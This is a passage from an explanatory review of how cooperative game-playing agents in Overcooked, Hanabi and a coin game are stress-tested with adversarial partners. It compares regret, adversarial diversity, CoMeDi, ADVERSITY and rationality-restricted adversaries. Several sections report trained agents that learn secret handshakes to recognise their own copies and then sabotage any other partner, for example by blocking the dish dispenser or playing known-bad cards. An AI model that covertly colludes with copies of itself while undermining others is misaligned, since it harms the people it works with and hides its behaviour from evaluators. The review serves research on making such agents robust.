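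*Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* does more to ensure that its kitchens are solvable, by keeping the essential objects within reach. Its generator uses the walls of the five original layouts and can produce up to 1.16 × 10^17 different kitchens. An agent trained across these kitchens with a copy of itself worked better with people than agents trained with many partners in one kitchen. Ruhdorfer and colleagues object that reusing the walls unfairly shows the agent part of the test in advance. When they retrained agents by this method and tested them in 32 kitchens made in other ways, the agents averaged only 0.46 points, against 19.9 for the PAIRED agents. A generator, like a list of tests, reflects its designers' ideas of what a kitchen might look like.

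Adding kitchens does not solve the problem of the partner either. *Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2025) generated 6,000 kitchens and tested its agents in five unseen ones. They beat the alternatives in all five, but their partner was a human proxy tuned to human data, so the scores depend on how well that proxy represents people.

The clearest evidence that partners need to vary as well comes from *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026). In the paper's simple foraging game, two players earn a reward only if they both go to the same one of two goals and stay there. Agents trained in a single version of the game failed when the goals moved. Agents trained with a copy of themselves in many versions coped well with new goal positions but scored lower with a new partner. When both the positions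 and the partner were new, they earned about half as much as agents trained with many partners across many versions.

The same thing happened in Overcooked, where agents trained across many kitchens still formed conventions. Zhang and colleagues placed a group of these agents in the same spot in the Counter Circuit kitchen, just below a pot, facing left and holding an onion. Some tended to walk left, while others tended to turn to the pot. When 73 people played with agents in Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit, the agent that had practised with a group of such partners scored higher than the one that had practised only with a copy of itself. A tester who changed the kitchen but always paired the agent with its copy would have missed this weakness, because the copy follows the same conventions as the agent.

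## Does it help to score the reward the agent missed?

An adversary that looks only for low scores will end up blocking the serving counter. When Fontaine and colleagues searched for difficult kitchens, they avoided the equivalent problem by subtracting the guessing robot's score from the informed robot's. A tester can make a similar comparison with partners, by taking the best score anyone could earn with a given partner and subtracting what the tested agent earns. Researchers call the difference regret. For a tested agent π and a partner μ,

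regret(π, μ) = V(BR(μ), μ) − V(π, μ)

where BR(μ) is a best response to μ. Regret is never negative, and it is zero when nobody could do better with that partner than the agent does. A partner who blocks the counter all game gives every agent a regret of zero, so an adversary that maximizes regret has no reason to choose it.

### Regret in the design of mazes

The PAIRED method, from *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, uses regret to build training environments. In one example, an adversary places obstacles in a maze while an agent learns to reach the goal. An adversary that minimizes the agent's reward walls off the goal. PAIRED adds a second learner, the antagonist, which attempts the same maze. The adversary's reward is the antagonist's score minus the agent's.

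If the goal is walled off, the agent and the antagonist both score zero, and so does the adversary. To earn anything, the adversary has to build a maze that the antagonist can solve and the agent can't. Once the agent learns to solve that maze too, the gap between their scores closes and the adversary has to find a harder one. Agents trained this way did better in unfamiliar mazes than agents trained with random obstacles or with an adversary that only minimized their reward.

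The antagonist stands in for a best response, which nobody knows in advance. Both learners try each maze several times, since any one attempt may go badly by chance. PAIRED then estimates regret as the antagonist's best score minus the agent's average.

The paper also proves that the policy with the smallest worst-case regret succeeds in every environment where success is possible, if two conditions hold. The first is that every result is clearly a success or a failure, meaning that the gap in reward between the two is larger than the spread of rewards within either. The second is that some policy succeeds in all of those environments.

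With partners, there may be no policy that succeeds wherever success is possible. Wang and colleagues give the example of two players who each pick up one of two objects at the same moment and succeed only if they pick different ones. One possible partner always takes the first object, and another always takes the second. An agent that takes the first object with probability p has a regret of p with the first partner and 1 − p with the second, so its worst-case regret is at least 0.5. A tester who found a regret of 0.5 here would have found that the partners' conventions conflict, not that the agent made a mistake.

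### How a partner can beat the measure

A more serious problem is that a partner can react to its teammate. Suppose the tested agent always walks clockwise round the Coordination Ring. The scores in this table are invented.

| Partner | Best possible score | Tested agent's score | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks the serving counter all game | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cooks well but walks counterclockwise | 200 | 40 | 160 |
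| Cooks well after a secret signal, and otherwise blocks the counter | 200 | 0 | 200 |

A tester wants the adversary to find the counterclockwise cook, but the partner with the secret signal produces more regret. Researchers call such a signal a handshake. A policy uses it to recognise its own teammate, cooperates with that teammate and sabotages everyone else. The task counts as solvable because a teammate who knows the handshake can earn 200. The tested agent earns nothing because it doesn't know the handshake, so the tester learns no more about its cooking than from a blocked counter.

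A maze can't do this, because its walls are in the same place for every agent. Wang and colleagues point out that methods like PAIRED normally choose only the starting state of an environment, after which fixed rules determine what happens. A partner keeps choosing actions throughout the game.

Lauffer and colleagues had PAIRED's adversary control a partner in STORM, the coin-matching game, and the resulting agent reached only 0.13 in training. They attribute the failure to sabotage, since the adversary can work with the antagonist and refuse to work with the agent.

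Regret can also favor a poor partner when no handshake is involved. In a small game from Wang and colleagues, the agent chooses A or B and its partner chooses X or Y. The team scores 5 if the partner chooses X, whatever the agent does. If the partner chooses Y, the team scores 1 when the agent chooses A and 0 when it chooses B. The agent's regret is therefore zero with X, because it can't miss any reward, and equals the probability that it chooses B with Y. So the adversary plays Y, and the team gets at most 1 point when it could have had 5. This exposes a real mistake, since B is never better than A, but only with a partner that gives up most of the reward.

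### Training partners to be incompatible

The same problem arises when researchers build a varied set of partners for training or testing agents. They can get variety by rewarding policies for acting differently from one another, but many differences in action don't affect a teammate. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh, 2023) describes two teams of cooks that divide the work in the same way but walk different routes. A cook from one team could join the other without trouble, yet a measure based on actions counts the two teams as different.

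In *Generating Diverse Cooperative Agents by Learning Incompatible Policies*, Charakorn, Manoonpong and Dilokthanakul (2023) measure variety by compatibility instead. They prove that policies that can't work together are not similar, so they train each policy to score well with its own teammate and badly with the others in the set. This is called adversarial diversity. Rahman and colleagues developed a related method, BRDiv (best-response diversity), which looks for partners that each need a different best response.

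In its simplest form, adversarial diversity trains a new policy π to maximize

V(π, π) − V(π, π′)

where π′ is a policy already in the set. If π is its own best teammate, this is exactly the regret of π′ when π is its partner. Training for adversarial diversity therefore amounts to searching for a partner with which an existing policy has high regret.

When players have no way to recognise each other, the approach can work well. Sarkar and colleagues tested it in a game called Blind Bandits, in which two players each choose left or right several times without seeing the other's moves. Many combinations of moves earn one reward, and a single combination earns another. With three moves each, players choosing at random earn the easier reward in a quarter of games and the harder one in 1 game out of 64. When the researchers trained pairs of policies to act differently, both policies nearly always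 settled on the easier reward. When they trained the second policy for low cross-play instead, it consistently found the harder one. Charakorn and colleagues' method likewise found more solutions than earlier methods in games with several possible goals, and training with its partners produced more robust agents in a version of Overcooked with several recipes.

Overcooked gives players plenty of ways to recognise each other. In an example from Sarkar and colleagues, one cook starts the game by leaving a dish in a strange place. In self-play, the teammate completes the handshake by picking up the dish, and both start cooking. A cook from another team ignores the dish and keeps fetching onions, so the first cook sabotages the game. The two teams may cook identically after the handshake, so the low cross-play score doesn't show that their conventions differ.

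This behavior emerges without being programmed because training reverses the reward in cross-play, so a policy scores better if it acts differently in self-play and cross-play. The handshake can determine whether the policy cooperates by the second timestep, so it barely lowers the self-play score. The sabotage doesn't lower that score at all, because two copies of the policy never reach a position where the handshake has failed.

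Sarkar and colleagues also derive a formula that shows what this kind of training leaves out. Suppose each future partner plays with whichever policy in the set suits them best. Adding a new policy π to the set raises the average score by at least

p × (V(π, π) − V(π, π*))

where π* is the existing policy that works best with π, and p is the share of future partners who play like π. If one person in ten walks counterclockwise, and the scores are those in the table above, adding the counterclockwise cook is worth at least 0.1 × 160 = 16 points. For the cook with the secret signal, the difference in brackets is 200, but p is practically zero, so the formula promises no gain at all. Researchers don't know p, so training maximizes the difference in brackets and ignores how many people would ever play that way.

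In *Tackling Cooperative Incompatibility for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) make the broader objection that pursuing a fixed goal of high self-play and low cross-play scores doesn't guarantee that the policies in the set get better at coordinating.

### Hiding the partner in Hanabi

If a policy sabotages only when it recognises a stranger, one remedy is to stop it from telling who its partner is. *Adversarial Diversity in Hanabi* (Cui, Lupu and colleagues, 2023) did this in a card game where players see their partner's cards but not their own. They try to build five piles of cards in order and give each other a limited number of hints about colors and ranks. A perfect score is 25. The team loses a life when a player plays a card that doesn't fit, and scores zero if it loses three.

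This makes sabotage easy. The researchers first trained agents with a simplified version of the method Charakorn and colleagues used. Each agent played three quarters of its games with itself and the rest with an existing agent, where the reward was reversed. The trained agents scored almost 24 with themselves and practically zero with the existing agent. They kept the second score low by playing cards that the hints had already shown to be unplayable, which Cui and colleagues count as sabotage.

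The researchers' own method, called ADVERSITY, plays ordinary games but does not learn from their actual rewards. At each turn, it does the following:

1. The policy looks at everything it has seen so far and chooses an action.
2. The program picks an imaginary partner, which is the existing agent with probability λ and a copy of the policy otherwise.
3. The program deals the hidden cards again. If the partner is the existing agent, it chooses cards that would be likely if that agent had made all the earlier moves. If the partner is a copy, it uses the habits of an earlier version of the policy instead.
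4. The program applies the policy's action and the imaginary partner's reply to these cards. Any reward counts against the policy if the partner is the existing agent, and in its favor otherwise.
5. The real game continues with the original cards.

The redealing works because players can mean different things by the same hint. If one agent hints at a card to say "play this" and another to say "keep this", the same history implies different hidden cards depending on which agent gave the hint.

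The policy can't learn to sabotage strangers, because the same history may occur with either partner. At the start of training λ is 0.25, so throwing away a card would hurt a copy of the policy three times as often as it hurt the existing agent. The policy can still gain from an action that a copy would understand and the existing agent would misread. Training runs through seven levels, each building on the habits learned in the one before, and λ falls to zero along the way. The first level treats earlier moves as random, so a hint conveys only what it literally states. This discourages the policy from inventing private codes.

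The table compares the two methods when each new agent plays with the existing agent it was trained to differ from.

| Existing agent | Plain method: score | Plain method: sabotages per game | ADVERSITY: score | ADVERSITY: sabotages per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank Bot (prefers rank hints) | 0.0 | 2.36 | 1.94 | 0.06 |
| Color Bot (prefers color hints) | 0.01 | 1.14 | 2.98 | 0.10 |
| Clone Bot (imitates people) | 0.0 | 2.17 | 7.48 | 0.05 |
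| OBL (avoids private codes) | 0.0 | 2.04 | 9.07 | 0.09 |

The ADVERSITY agents scored about 24 when playing with themselves, so they had not become less skilled. Their rate of sabotage was close to the OBL agents' self-play rate of 0.057 per game, which the researchers attribute to mistakes and risky bets. The plain method's sabotage figure for Color Bot is probably too low. A color hint often doesn't prove that a card is unplayable, so the agent played cards blindly. These are terrible moves, but they don't count as sabotage under the researchers' strict definition.

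The agents' scores with other partners are the most useful check. One ADVERSITY agent trained against Rank Bot scored 2.21 with it but 19.84 with Color Bot and 20.57 with OBL. A real difference in convention should produce this pattern, causing trouble with some partners and not others. The corresponding agent from the plain method scored 1.09 with Color Bot and 0.52 with OBL, although nobody had trained it to fail with them.

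Cui and colleagues say the method's main limitation is how much computing it needs. The method also depends on hidden cards. In Overcooked, both cooks can see the whole kitchen, so the program has nothing to deal again. A dish left untouched in a strange place may be impossible in self-play, and the program can't reinterpret the scene to make it possible.

### Hiding the partner in a kitchen

Sarkar and colleagues took a different route, which was to make those positions part of self-play. Their method, CoMeDi, trains one convention at a time. The first comes from ordinary self-play. Each later policy π trains against π*, the earlier convention that works best with it, and maximizes

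V(π, π) − αV(π, π*) + βM(π, π*)

where α and β are weights and M is the reward from a third kind of game called mixed-play.

A mixed-play game has two phases, and the program switches from the first to the second at a random time. Before the switch, the program randomly picks either π or π* to choose each cook's action at every timestep, and π learns nothing from this phase. After the switch, π controls both cooks and learns from the reward as usual. Nothing in the kitchen shows that the switch has happened.

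Suppose a cook leaves a dish in a strange place and nobody picks it up. The game may be cross-play, where sabotage is rewarded, or mixed-play that has just switched to self-play, where sabotage loses reward. If β is large enough, the policy does better by cooking than by sabotaging.

The right size for β depends on the task. Sarkar and colleagues tried four values in Balance Beam, a game in which two players on a line of five spots try to land on the same spot twice in a row. A perfect score is 2, and stepping off the line ends the game with a penalty. Without mixed-play, a player stepped off the line in 16 percent of cross-play games, and the new convention scored only 1.616 with itself. With β = 0.5, nobody stepped off and the new convention scored a perfect 2. With β = 1, the new convention played exactly like the first in 24 percent of games, although it was trained to be different.

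The researchers then tested CoMeDi with 25 people. Each person played two 40-second rounds with each of four agents, first in Cramped Room and then in Coordination Ring. One agent came from self-play. The other three each learned from a different set of eight policies: one set rewarded for acting differently, one trained for low cross-play scores without mixed-play, and one trained with CoMeDi. The scores appear to count soups, not points.

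| Agent | Coordination Ring | Cramped Room |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 2.08 | 3.68 |
| Policies rewarded for acting differently | 2.24 | 3.36 |
| Low cross-play without mixed-play | 2.48 | 4.28 |
| CoMeDi | 3.68 | 4.72 |

CoMeDi's lead over each of the other agents was significant in both kitchens (p < .001). The most important comparison is with the agent in the row above, because the two differ only in mixed-play. In simulations with two other unfamiliar partners across five kitchens, CoMeDi also beat that agent in eight of ten pairings.

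CoMeDi scored higher than an expert human player, who averaged 3.25 in Coordination Ring (p = .045). That comparison is weaker than the others because the expert played in person with a separate group of only eight people.

The study also gives a rough estimate of p, the share of people who follow each convention. The researchers used a classifier to match situations from the Coordination Ring games to CoMeDi's eight conventions. Of the 25 people, 20 mostly followed the first convention (the ordinary self-play one), three mostly followed the eighth, and two mostly followed the third. Three of the eight conventions were almost never the best match. But no one kept to a single convention throughout, which may be why an agent that knew several did so much better than the self-play agent.

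Sarkar and colleagues acknowledge that mixed-play fails if a policy can signal without losing reward. For example, a cook might turn round twice while waiting for soup, and a policy could repeat a signal like that throughout the game. Whenever mixed-play switched to self-play, the two copies would detect each other's signals and immediately start cooperating. The policy could still sabotage any partner that didn't give the signal.

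### When there is nothing to hide

Lauffer and colleagues argue that hiding the partner's identity can't solve the whole problem. In their example, one player picks a row at the same time as the other picks a column, and then the game ends.

| | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| **B** | 0 | −1 | 1 |

Suppose a researcher wants two pairs of players that follow different conventions. Sensibly, one pair would play A and C, and the other would play B and E. Each pair scores 1 in self-play. In cross-play, where the pairs swap partners, one new pair plays A and E, the other plays B and C, and both score 0. The self-play total is therefore 2 higher than the cross-play total.

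If the first pair's column player switches from C to D, that pair's score drops to 0.9, but B now scores −1 against D in cross-play. The self-play scores add up to 1.9 and the cross-play scores to −1, so the difference rises to 2.9. Adversarial diversity therefore selects D, even though D scores less than C in both rows. D is a dominated move, so a player trying to score points would never choose it.

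The column player doesn't need to recognise its partner to do this, because it plays D with every partner. Both repairs work by making self-play and cross-play look alike, so neither helps here, where the player sees nothing before it moves. Mixed-play could at most put more weight on self-play. Even if it doubled that weight, switching to D would lose 0.2 and gain 1.

Regret has the same fault. An agent that plays B has a regret of 1 with a partner who plays C and 0.9 − (−1) = 1.9 with one who plays D, so the adversary chooses D. A teammate who plays A still gets 0.9 with this partner, so playing D is not sabotage in the sense used here. It exposes a weakness in the agent, but a partner who plays C would expose the same one without giving up reward.

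Something similar may happen in the Cramped Room kitchen. Policies that Lauffer and colleagues trained there with CoMeDi scored 220 with their own teammates and 2 with others. This is hardly better than adversarial diversity without any repair, which scored 240 and 1.25, and the CoMeDi policies also blocked the dish dispenser. Good play in this kitchen doesn't require incompatible habits, because the researchers' own method, described in the next section, produced policies that scored 240 with either kind of partner.

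They found clearer evidence of deliberate harm in STORM, where they added a square that takes 0.1 points from both players for every timestep that either stands on it. CoMeDi's policy learned to accumulate a large negative score in cross-play. These results may depend on the weight given to mixed-play, as the Balance Beam results did, but they show that the method doesn't reliably prevent sabotage.

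### A poor test can still be useful training

CoMeDi nevertheless did well in Wang and colleagues' comparison of ROTATE with six other methods. The table gives average scores for three of the six, either in points or as the percentage of food collected.

| Task | PAIRED | BRDiv | CoMeDi | CoMeDi's rank among the seven methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 186.2 | 175.0 | 168.3 | 7th |
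| Cramped Room | 85.8 | 100.3 | 145.2 | 2nd |
| Counter Circuit | 75.3 | 44.8 | 71.7 | 4th |
| Coordination Ring | 101.6 | 66.8 | 111.6 | 2nd |
| Forced Coordination | 50.5 | 87.2 | 103.5 | 2nd |
| Level-Based Foraging | 63.8% | 77.2% | 85.8% | 2nd |

CoMeDi beat BRDiv, which has no mixed-play, in every task except Asymmetric Advantages. With human proxies, CoMeDi was about level with ROTATE in Cramped Room and Counter Circuit but well behind in Asymmetric Advantages, where it scored 0.43 to ROTATE's 0.70, as a fraction of the proxy's score with a copy of itself. Wang and colleagues credit mixed-play for CoMeDi's performance, and note that it resembles their own way of measuring regret from positions throughout the game. They also suggest that PAIRED did poorly partly because it trains the adversary, the antagonist and the agent together, which may prevent varied conventions from emerging.

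In Coordination Ring, CoMeDi's agent averaged nearly as high a score as ROTATE's (111.6 against 115.5), but with its worst teammate it reached only 0.28 of the achievable score, while ROTATE's reached 0.42. Wang and colleagues found that CoMeDi's high average came mainly from teammates trained by ordinary reinforcement learning.

In Cramped Room, CoMeDi produced saboteurs in one study and the second-best agent in another. The two groups ran and tuned the method separately, which may explain part of the difference. They also measured different things. Lauffer and colleagues looked at how the partners behaved, while Wang and colleagues looked at how well an agent played after training with such partners. An agent in training meets the same partner many times, so it can learn that partner's handshake and then learn to cook. An agent under test has a fixed policy and can't learn the handshake,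 so it will score near zero with that partner however well it cooperates with everyone else.

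## What if the adversary must be the best partner for someone?

A partner who wanted points would never play the ruinous move in the matrix game, or stand at the serving counter until time ran out. Lauffer and colleagues turn this into a rule. The adversary may use only policies that are a best response to at least one possible partner. It can be a dreadful teammate for the tested agent, as long as it is the best teammate somebody else could have. They call a search under this rule rationality-preserving policy optimization. For a tested agent π, the adversary looks for the policy μ that gives the lowest

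V(π, μ), subject to μ ∈ BR(π′) for some policy π′

where BR(π′) now means the set of all best responses to π′. The choice of π′ is free, so it doesn't have to be the tested agent or anyone the agent will ever meet.

In a zero-sum game, the rule changes nothing, because the policy that hurts the tested agent most is also the best response to that agent. A perfect attack on one of Gleave and colleagues' simulated robots would therefore satisfy the rule.

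### The matrix game under the new rule

In the game with one ruinous move, C earns 1 with A and 0 with B, D earns 0 with A and 1 with B, and E earns −1 with either. C is the best response to a partner who plays A, and D is the best response to one who plays B. E is never a best response, so the adversary can use only C, D or a mixture of the two.

If the agent always plays A, the adversary plays D and the agent scores 0. The agent can raise its score by playing B more often. Its best choice is to play A and B equally often, which scores 0.5 whether the adversary plays C or D. The restricted test therefore ranks the evenly mixed agent above the one that always plays A, whereas both scored −1 against the unrestricted adversary.

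The rule also excludes two partners that caused trouble earlier. The first plays the dominated move that adversarial diversity selects, which can't be a best response because another move scores higher with every partner. The second switches between two columns worth at most 0.9 when a third is always worth 1. Under the rule it has to choose the third column, so every agent scores 1.

An adversary can obey the rule and still act against the agent's interests. Lauffer and colleagues also tried the game of chicken, where the players have different rewards. If only one player gives way, that player gets −1 and the other gets 1. If neither gives way, both get −10. Holding out is the best response to someone who gives way, so the adversary always holds out and the agent learns to yield, as it would without the rule.

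### Steering the adversary through a third player

Ordinary reinforcement learning can raise or lower a score, but it can't directly check that a policy is a best response to some partner. Lauffer and colleagues work around this with rational policy gradient, a method that adds a third player called the manipulator.

The adversary plays with the manipulator and learns only to earn as much as possible with it. The manipulator has the hostile goal of making the tested agent and the adversary score badly together. It never plays with the tested agent, so it can pursue this goal only by changing its own behavior, which changes what the adversary learns. After training, the researchers discard the manipulator and keep the adversary.

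Let θ be the numbers that determine the adversary's policy and φ those that determine the manipulator's. V(φ, θ) is the reward those two earn together, and V(π, θ) is what the tested agent earns with the adversary. The gradient ∇ gives the direction of change that raises a reward fastest, and each α is a step size. One round of training goes like this:

1. The program copies the adversary (θ′ = θ) and lets the copy learn from games with the manipulator for N steps: θ′ ← θ′ + α₁∇V(φ, θ′), with the gradient taken in θ′.
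2. The copy plays with the tested agent, and the manipulator changes in the direction that would have lowered their score: φ ← φ − α₂∇V(π, θ′), with the gradient taken in φ.
3. The program discards the copy, and the real adversary takes one learning step with the manipulator: θ ← θ + α₃∇V(φ, θ), with the gradient taken in θ.

In the second step, φ affects V(π, θ′) indirectly, through θ′, which depends on φ because the copy learned from games with the manipulator. Researchers call this kind of influence opponent shaping.

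In the matrix game, suppose the adversary plays C with probability q and D otherwise, and the manipulator plays A with probability m and B otherwise. Their expected score together is mq + (1 − m)(1 − q), which changes with q at a rate of 2m − 1. A learning step of size 0.1 therefore changes q to q + 0.1(2m − 1). If the tested agent always plays A, its expected score is the new value of q. Starting from q = 0.5, a manipulator that plays A moves q to 0.6, and one that plays B moves it to 0.4. So the manipulator shifts towards B, the adversary learns to play D in response, and the agent's score falls towards zero. The manipulator can't teach the adversary to play E, because E scores −1 whichever row the manipulator picks.

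When the tested agent was learning too, enough lookahead steps (the researchers tried one to four) led it to settle on the even mix of A and B, which is normally an unstable solution. In rock-paper-scissors, the cycling described earlier stopped only when the manipulator looked more than about eight steps ahead.

In a larger game, the program has to estimate these gradients from sampled games, and the usual estimates leave out how the manipulator affected the adversary's learning. The researchers used an estimator that includes that effect. They also chose a simple learning algorithm over PPO, because PPO limits the size of each update and they thought this might interfere. The manipulator often needed to learn much faster than the adversary to have any influence. In STORM, the coin-matching game, its step size was 80 times the adversary's.

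One more ingredient turns out to matter a good deal. An adversary that has only ever played with the manipulator may face unfamiliar positions when it meets the tested agent, and it may then fail simply because it doesn't know what to do. To prevent this, Lauffer and colleagues give the adversary a small amount of practice with the tested agent, which they call partner-play. The adversary then maximizes

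(1 − ε)V(φ, θ) + εV(π, θ)

where ε was 0.1 in Overcooked, 0.15 in STORM and zero in the matrix games. If ε is too large, the manipulator loses all influence. The adversary also remains somebody's best response, at least if "somebody" can be a partner who behaves like the tested agent in a fraction ε of games and like the manipulator in the rest.

### A partner who goes round the other way

Lauffer and colleagues trained an agent by self-play in the Cramped Room kitchen, where it scored 240 when paired with a copy of itself. An unrestricted adversary blocked the dish dispenser and reduced the score to zero. The restricted attack, AP-RPG, produced a partner that moved counterclockwise around the room. The agent had learned to pass its partner clockwise, so when the two met, each waited for the other to get out of the way. Lauffer and colleagues report a score of 4.6 for this pair, or about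 one soup in every four games.

Both attacks reduce the score to almost zero, but only the second exposes a flaw that a developer can fix. The agent could learn to pass on either side, and it will probably need to, since the people in the Carroll study had no preferred direction. But a real person would probably score more than 4.6, because people who got stuck with a robot in the studies by Carroll and Fontaine soon learned to give way, and this adversary does not.

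Unlike the published version, an earlier version of the paper by Lauffer and colleagues reports that AP-RPG found a weakness in only two of five runs, with scores of 4.6 and 15.1. The other three runs missed a failure that was almost total. A single run that found nothing would therefore have been weak evidence that the agent was robust.

### Attacks in the coin game

In the STORM experiment, the unrestricted adversary held all seven tested agents to zero. Lauffer and colleagues then ran two attacks that follow the rule. AP-RPG searches for the lowest score, while PAIRED-A-RPG searches for the highest regret, using an antagonist that learns to play with the adversary while the tested agent stays fixed.

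Some of the tested agents came from the same family of methods. AT-RPG trains an agent and a restricted adversary together, PAIRED-RPG does the same with regret, and AD-RPG trains a set of policies to be incompatible under the rule. AT, PAIRED and AD are the versions without the rule.

| Tested agent's training | Score at end of training | Score under AP-RPG | Score under PAIRED-A-RPG |
|---|---|---|---|
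| Self-play | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.16 |
| AD-RPG | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.25 |
| PAIRED-RPG | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| AT-RPG | 0.65 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| PAIRED | 0.13 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| AT | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| AD | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The self-play agent looks almost perfect under AP-RPG and very weak under PAIRED-A-RPG. Both attacks follow the same rule, so AP-RPG's search failed. It didn't find a partner who collects the other colour, even though such a partner is somebody's best response. PAIRED-A-RPG, the regret attack, may do better because its manipulator also gains when the adversary succeeds with the antagonist, which rewards it for teaching a working convention different from the agent's own. But it isn't always the stronger attack, since the PAIRED agent scored lower under AP-RPG.

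That agent also did better under both attacks than in its own training. Its training partner was free to sabotage and the attackers weren't, so testing under the rule showed some skill that the training scores had hidden. The AT-RPG agent also improved, from 0.65 to 0.72 and 0.88, but this is less reassuring. If 0.65 was its score with the adversary it trained with, both later attacks were weaker than an adversary the researchers had already produced.

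The attacks may well have missed weaknesses even in the agents that look robust, so a high score proves very little, though a low score does prove that a weakness exists. The researchers hid the partner's position so that the agent couldn't adapt to its partner. Suppose that worked, and that the pair meets once per game, as top scores just under 1 suggest. If a share r of the agent's coins are red on average, it scores at most r with a partner who collects only red coins and at most 1 − r with one who collects only green, so it must score 0.5 or less with at least one of them. The rule allows both partners, because each is the best response to another player like itself. Yet the PAIRED-RPG agent scored about 0.85 under both attacks. Either it had found some way to adapt, perhaps by noticing which coins were gone, or neither attack found its worst partner.

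### Using the rule to train better partners

AD-RPG applies the rule to a whole set of policies. Lauffer and colleagues trained two policies at a time, each with its own manipulator. The manipulators' objective favored high self-play scores and low cross-play scores, with cross-play given a quarter of the weight.

In ordinary STORM, where players can see each other, the manipulators led one policy to collect red coins and the other green. Cross-play scores dropped but never reached zero, whereas CoMeDi's policies had driven them to zero. When the two policies met, each first collected its usual colour, then adapted by picking up a matching coin for part of the reward. The AD-RPG policies also stayed off the penalty square that CoMeDi's policy used to punish unfamiliar partners.

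In Cramped Room, where the plain method produced policies that blocked the dish dispenser, the AD-RPG policies scored 240 both with themselves and with each other. Lauffer and colleagues conclude that the kitchen allows very little real diversity and that agents score badly together there only if something rewards them for sabotage. But their own counterclockwise partner reduced a self-play agent's score to 4.6 without sabotaging anyone, which is hard to reconcile with that conclusion. More likely, conventions do exist in this kitchen, but a cook can learn to handle both directions without losing score. The AD-RPG policies had some practice with each other through partner-play, while the self-play agent had only played with a copy of itself.

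The researchers then paired policies from different methods across four Overcooked kitchens and two simplified versions of Hanabi. Each comparison used ten policies from self-play, ten from adversarial diversity and ten from AD-RPG, and every pair played 1,000 games. In Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit, pairs of AD-RPG policies from different runs scored well above pairs of self-play policies from different runs, and rarely scored close to zero. In Hanabi the advantage was smaller or absent.

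Forced Coordination gave the clearest result, and also showed that a flexible agent can't always make up for a rigid partner. An AD-RPG policy did almost perfectly when its partner passed the onions, because it could adapt to wherever they arrived. When the AD-RPG policy passed them, its partner had to adapt, and policies from the other methods could handle only one way of passing. All the partners in these comparisons were trained programs, so the results provide little direct evidence about people.

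### When every policy is a best response

Taken literally, the rule excludes no adversary in games where either player can make success impossible. Suppose one cook blocks the serving counter all game. The team scores zero whatever the other cook does, so every policy, including blocking, is a best response to the blocker. The rule requires only that an adversary be a best response to some possible partner, and the blocker is such a partner for every adversary.

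The matrix game avoids this only because neither A nor B ruins everything. Adding a third row, F, brings the problem back.

| | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| **B** | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| **F** | −1 | −1 | −1 |

With a partner who plays F, all three columns earn −1, so E is now a best response to some partner, even though no sensible agent would choose F. The adversary may therefore play E again, and every agent again earns −1.

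Game theorists studied the same difficulty in the 1980s. *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior and the Problem of Perfection* (Pearce, 1984) asked what an observer can infer about a game's outcome from the players' rationality and what they know. *Rationalizability* (Dean, 2017) restates one of Pearce's results, that a strategy is never a best response if and only if it is strictly dominated. A strategy is strictly dominated if some alternative, possibly a random mixture of strategies, earns more whatever the other player does. A strategy counts as a best response if it is best given some belief about the other player, such as that they will do one thing with probability p and another with probability 1 − p.

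The first half of the result holds because an alternative that earns more in every case also earns more on average, whatever the probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* gives an argument for the other half in the two-player case. Suppose a strategy is not a best response to any belief. In a zero-sum contest, one player proposes a replacement for it, the other chooses what the replacement will face, and the first player wins whatever the replacement gains over the original. For every belief, some replacement gains. Von Neumann's minimax theorem then guarantees that a single replacement, possibly mixed, gains whatever the second player chooses.

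So if partners may mix in this way, the rule excludes only strictly dominated policies. In the original matrix game, an even mixture of C and D earns 0.5 with either row, so it strictly dominates E. Once F is added, the mixture and E earn the same with F, so E is only weakly dominated, meaning the mixture is never worse and sometimes better. Blocking the serving counter is also weakly dominated, since any cook who sometimes serves soup does at least as well with every partner.

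Bernheim (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior*, developed the same theory independently of Pearce and found it "somewhat troubling" that rational players might use weakly dominated strategies. In an example credited to Mark Machina, two players each name a positive whole number, and the lower number wins. The only sensible choice is 1. But a player who is certain that the other will say 1 can't win with any number, and a player who is certain that the other will say 5 wins with 4, so some belief justifies every number. Bernheim answered that such choices are not strictly irrational. They look absurd because they depend on absolute certainty about the other player. Likewise, blocking the counter makes sense only for a cook who is certain that no soup will ever get through.

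Requiring more rationality doesn't solve the problem. In Bernheim's theory, the imagined partner must also be rational, as must the partner whom that partner imagines, and so on. But E and F are best responses to each other, so both meet this requirement at every level.

A better repair is to require the adversary to be a best response to a belief that gives every strategy of the other players a positive probability. *Admissibility in Games* (Brandenburger, Friedenberg and Keisler, 2008) starts from the standard result that a strategy is optimal under some belief of this kind exactly when it is not weakly dominated. The requirement would exclude E again, because even a tiny chance that the partner plays A or B makes C or D the better choice.

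### Handshakes and strange teammates

Because the rule allows ties, it also admits policies that use a handshake to recognize their own teammates and sabotage everyone else. Such a policy can still be its teammate's best response if the handshake doesn't lower their score together. The dispenser-blocking policies in Cramped Room earned as much with their own teammates as the AD-RPG policies did. If no policy can earn more there, the blocking policies satisfy the rule as written.

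Even without ties, the rule places no limit on how strange the "someone" may be. For example, it could be a cook who blocks the dish dispenser until its partner has stood at the serving counter for 300 timesteps, and then cooks normally. The only way to score with this teammate is to wait at the counter first, so a policy that does so is a true best response. When paired with the tested agent, that policy wastes three quarters of the game. Wang and colleagues, whose method the next section describes, therefore put their restriction on what the adversary can still achieve as the game goes on.

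### Why the algorithm does better than its definition

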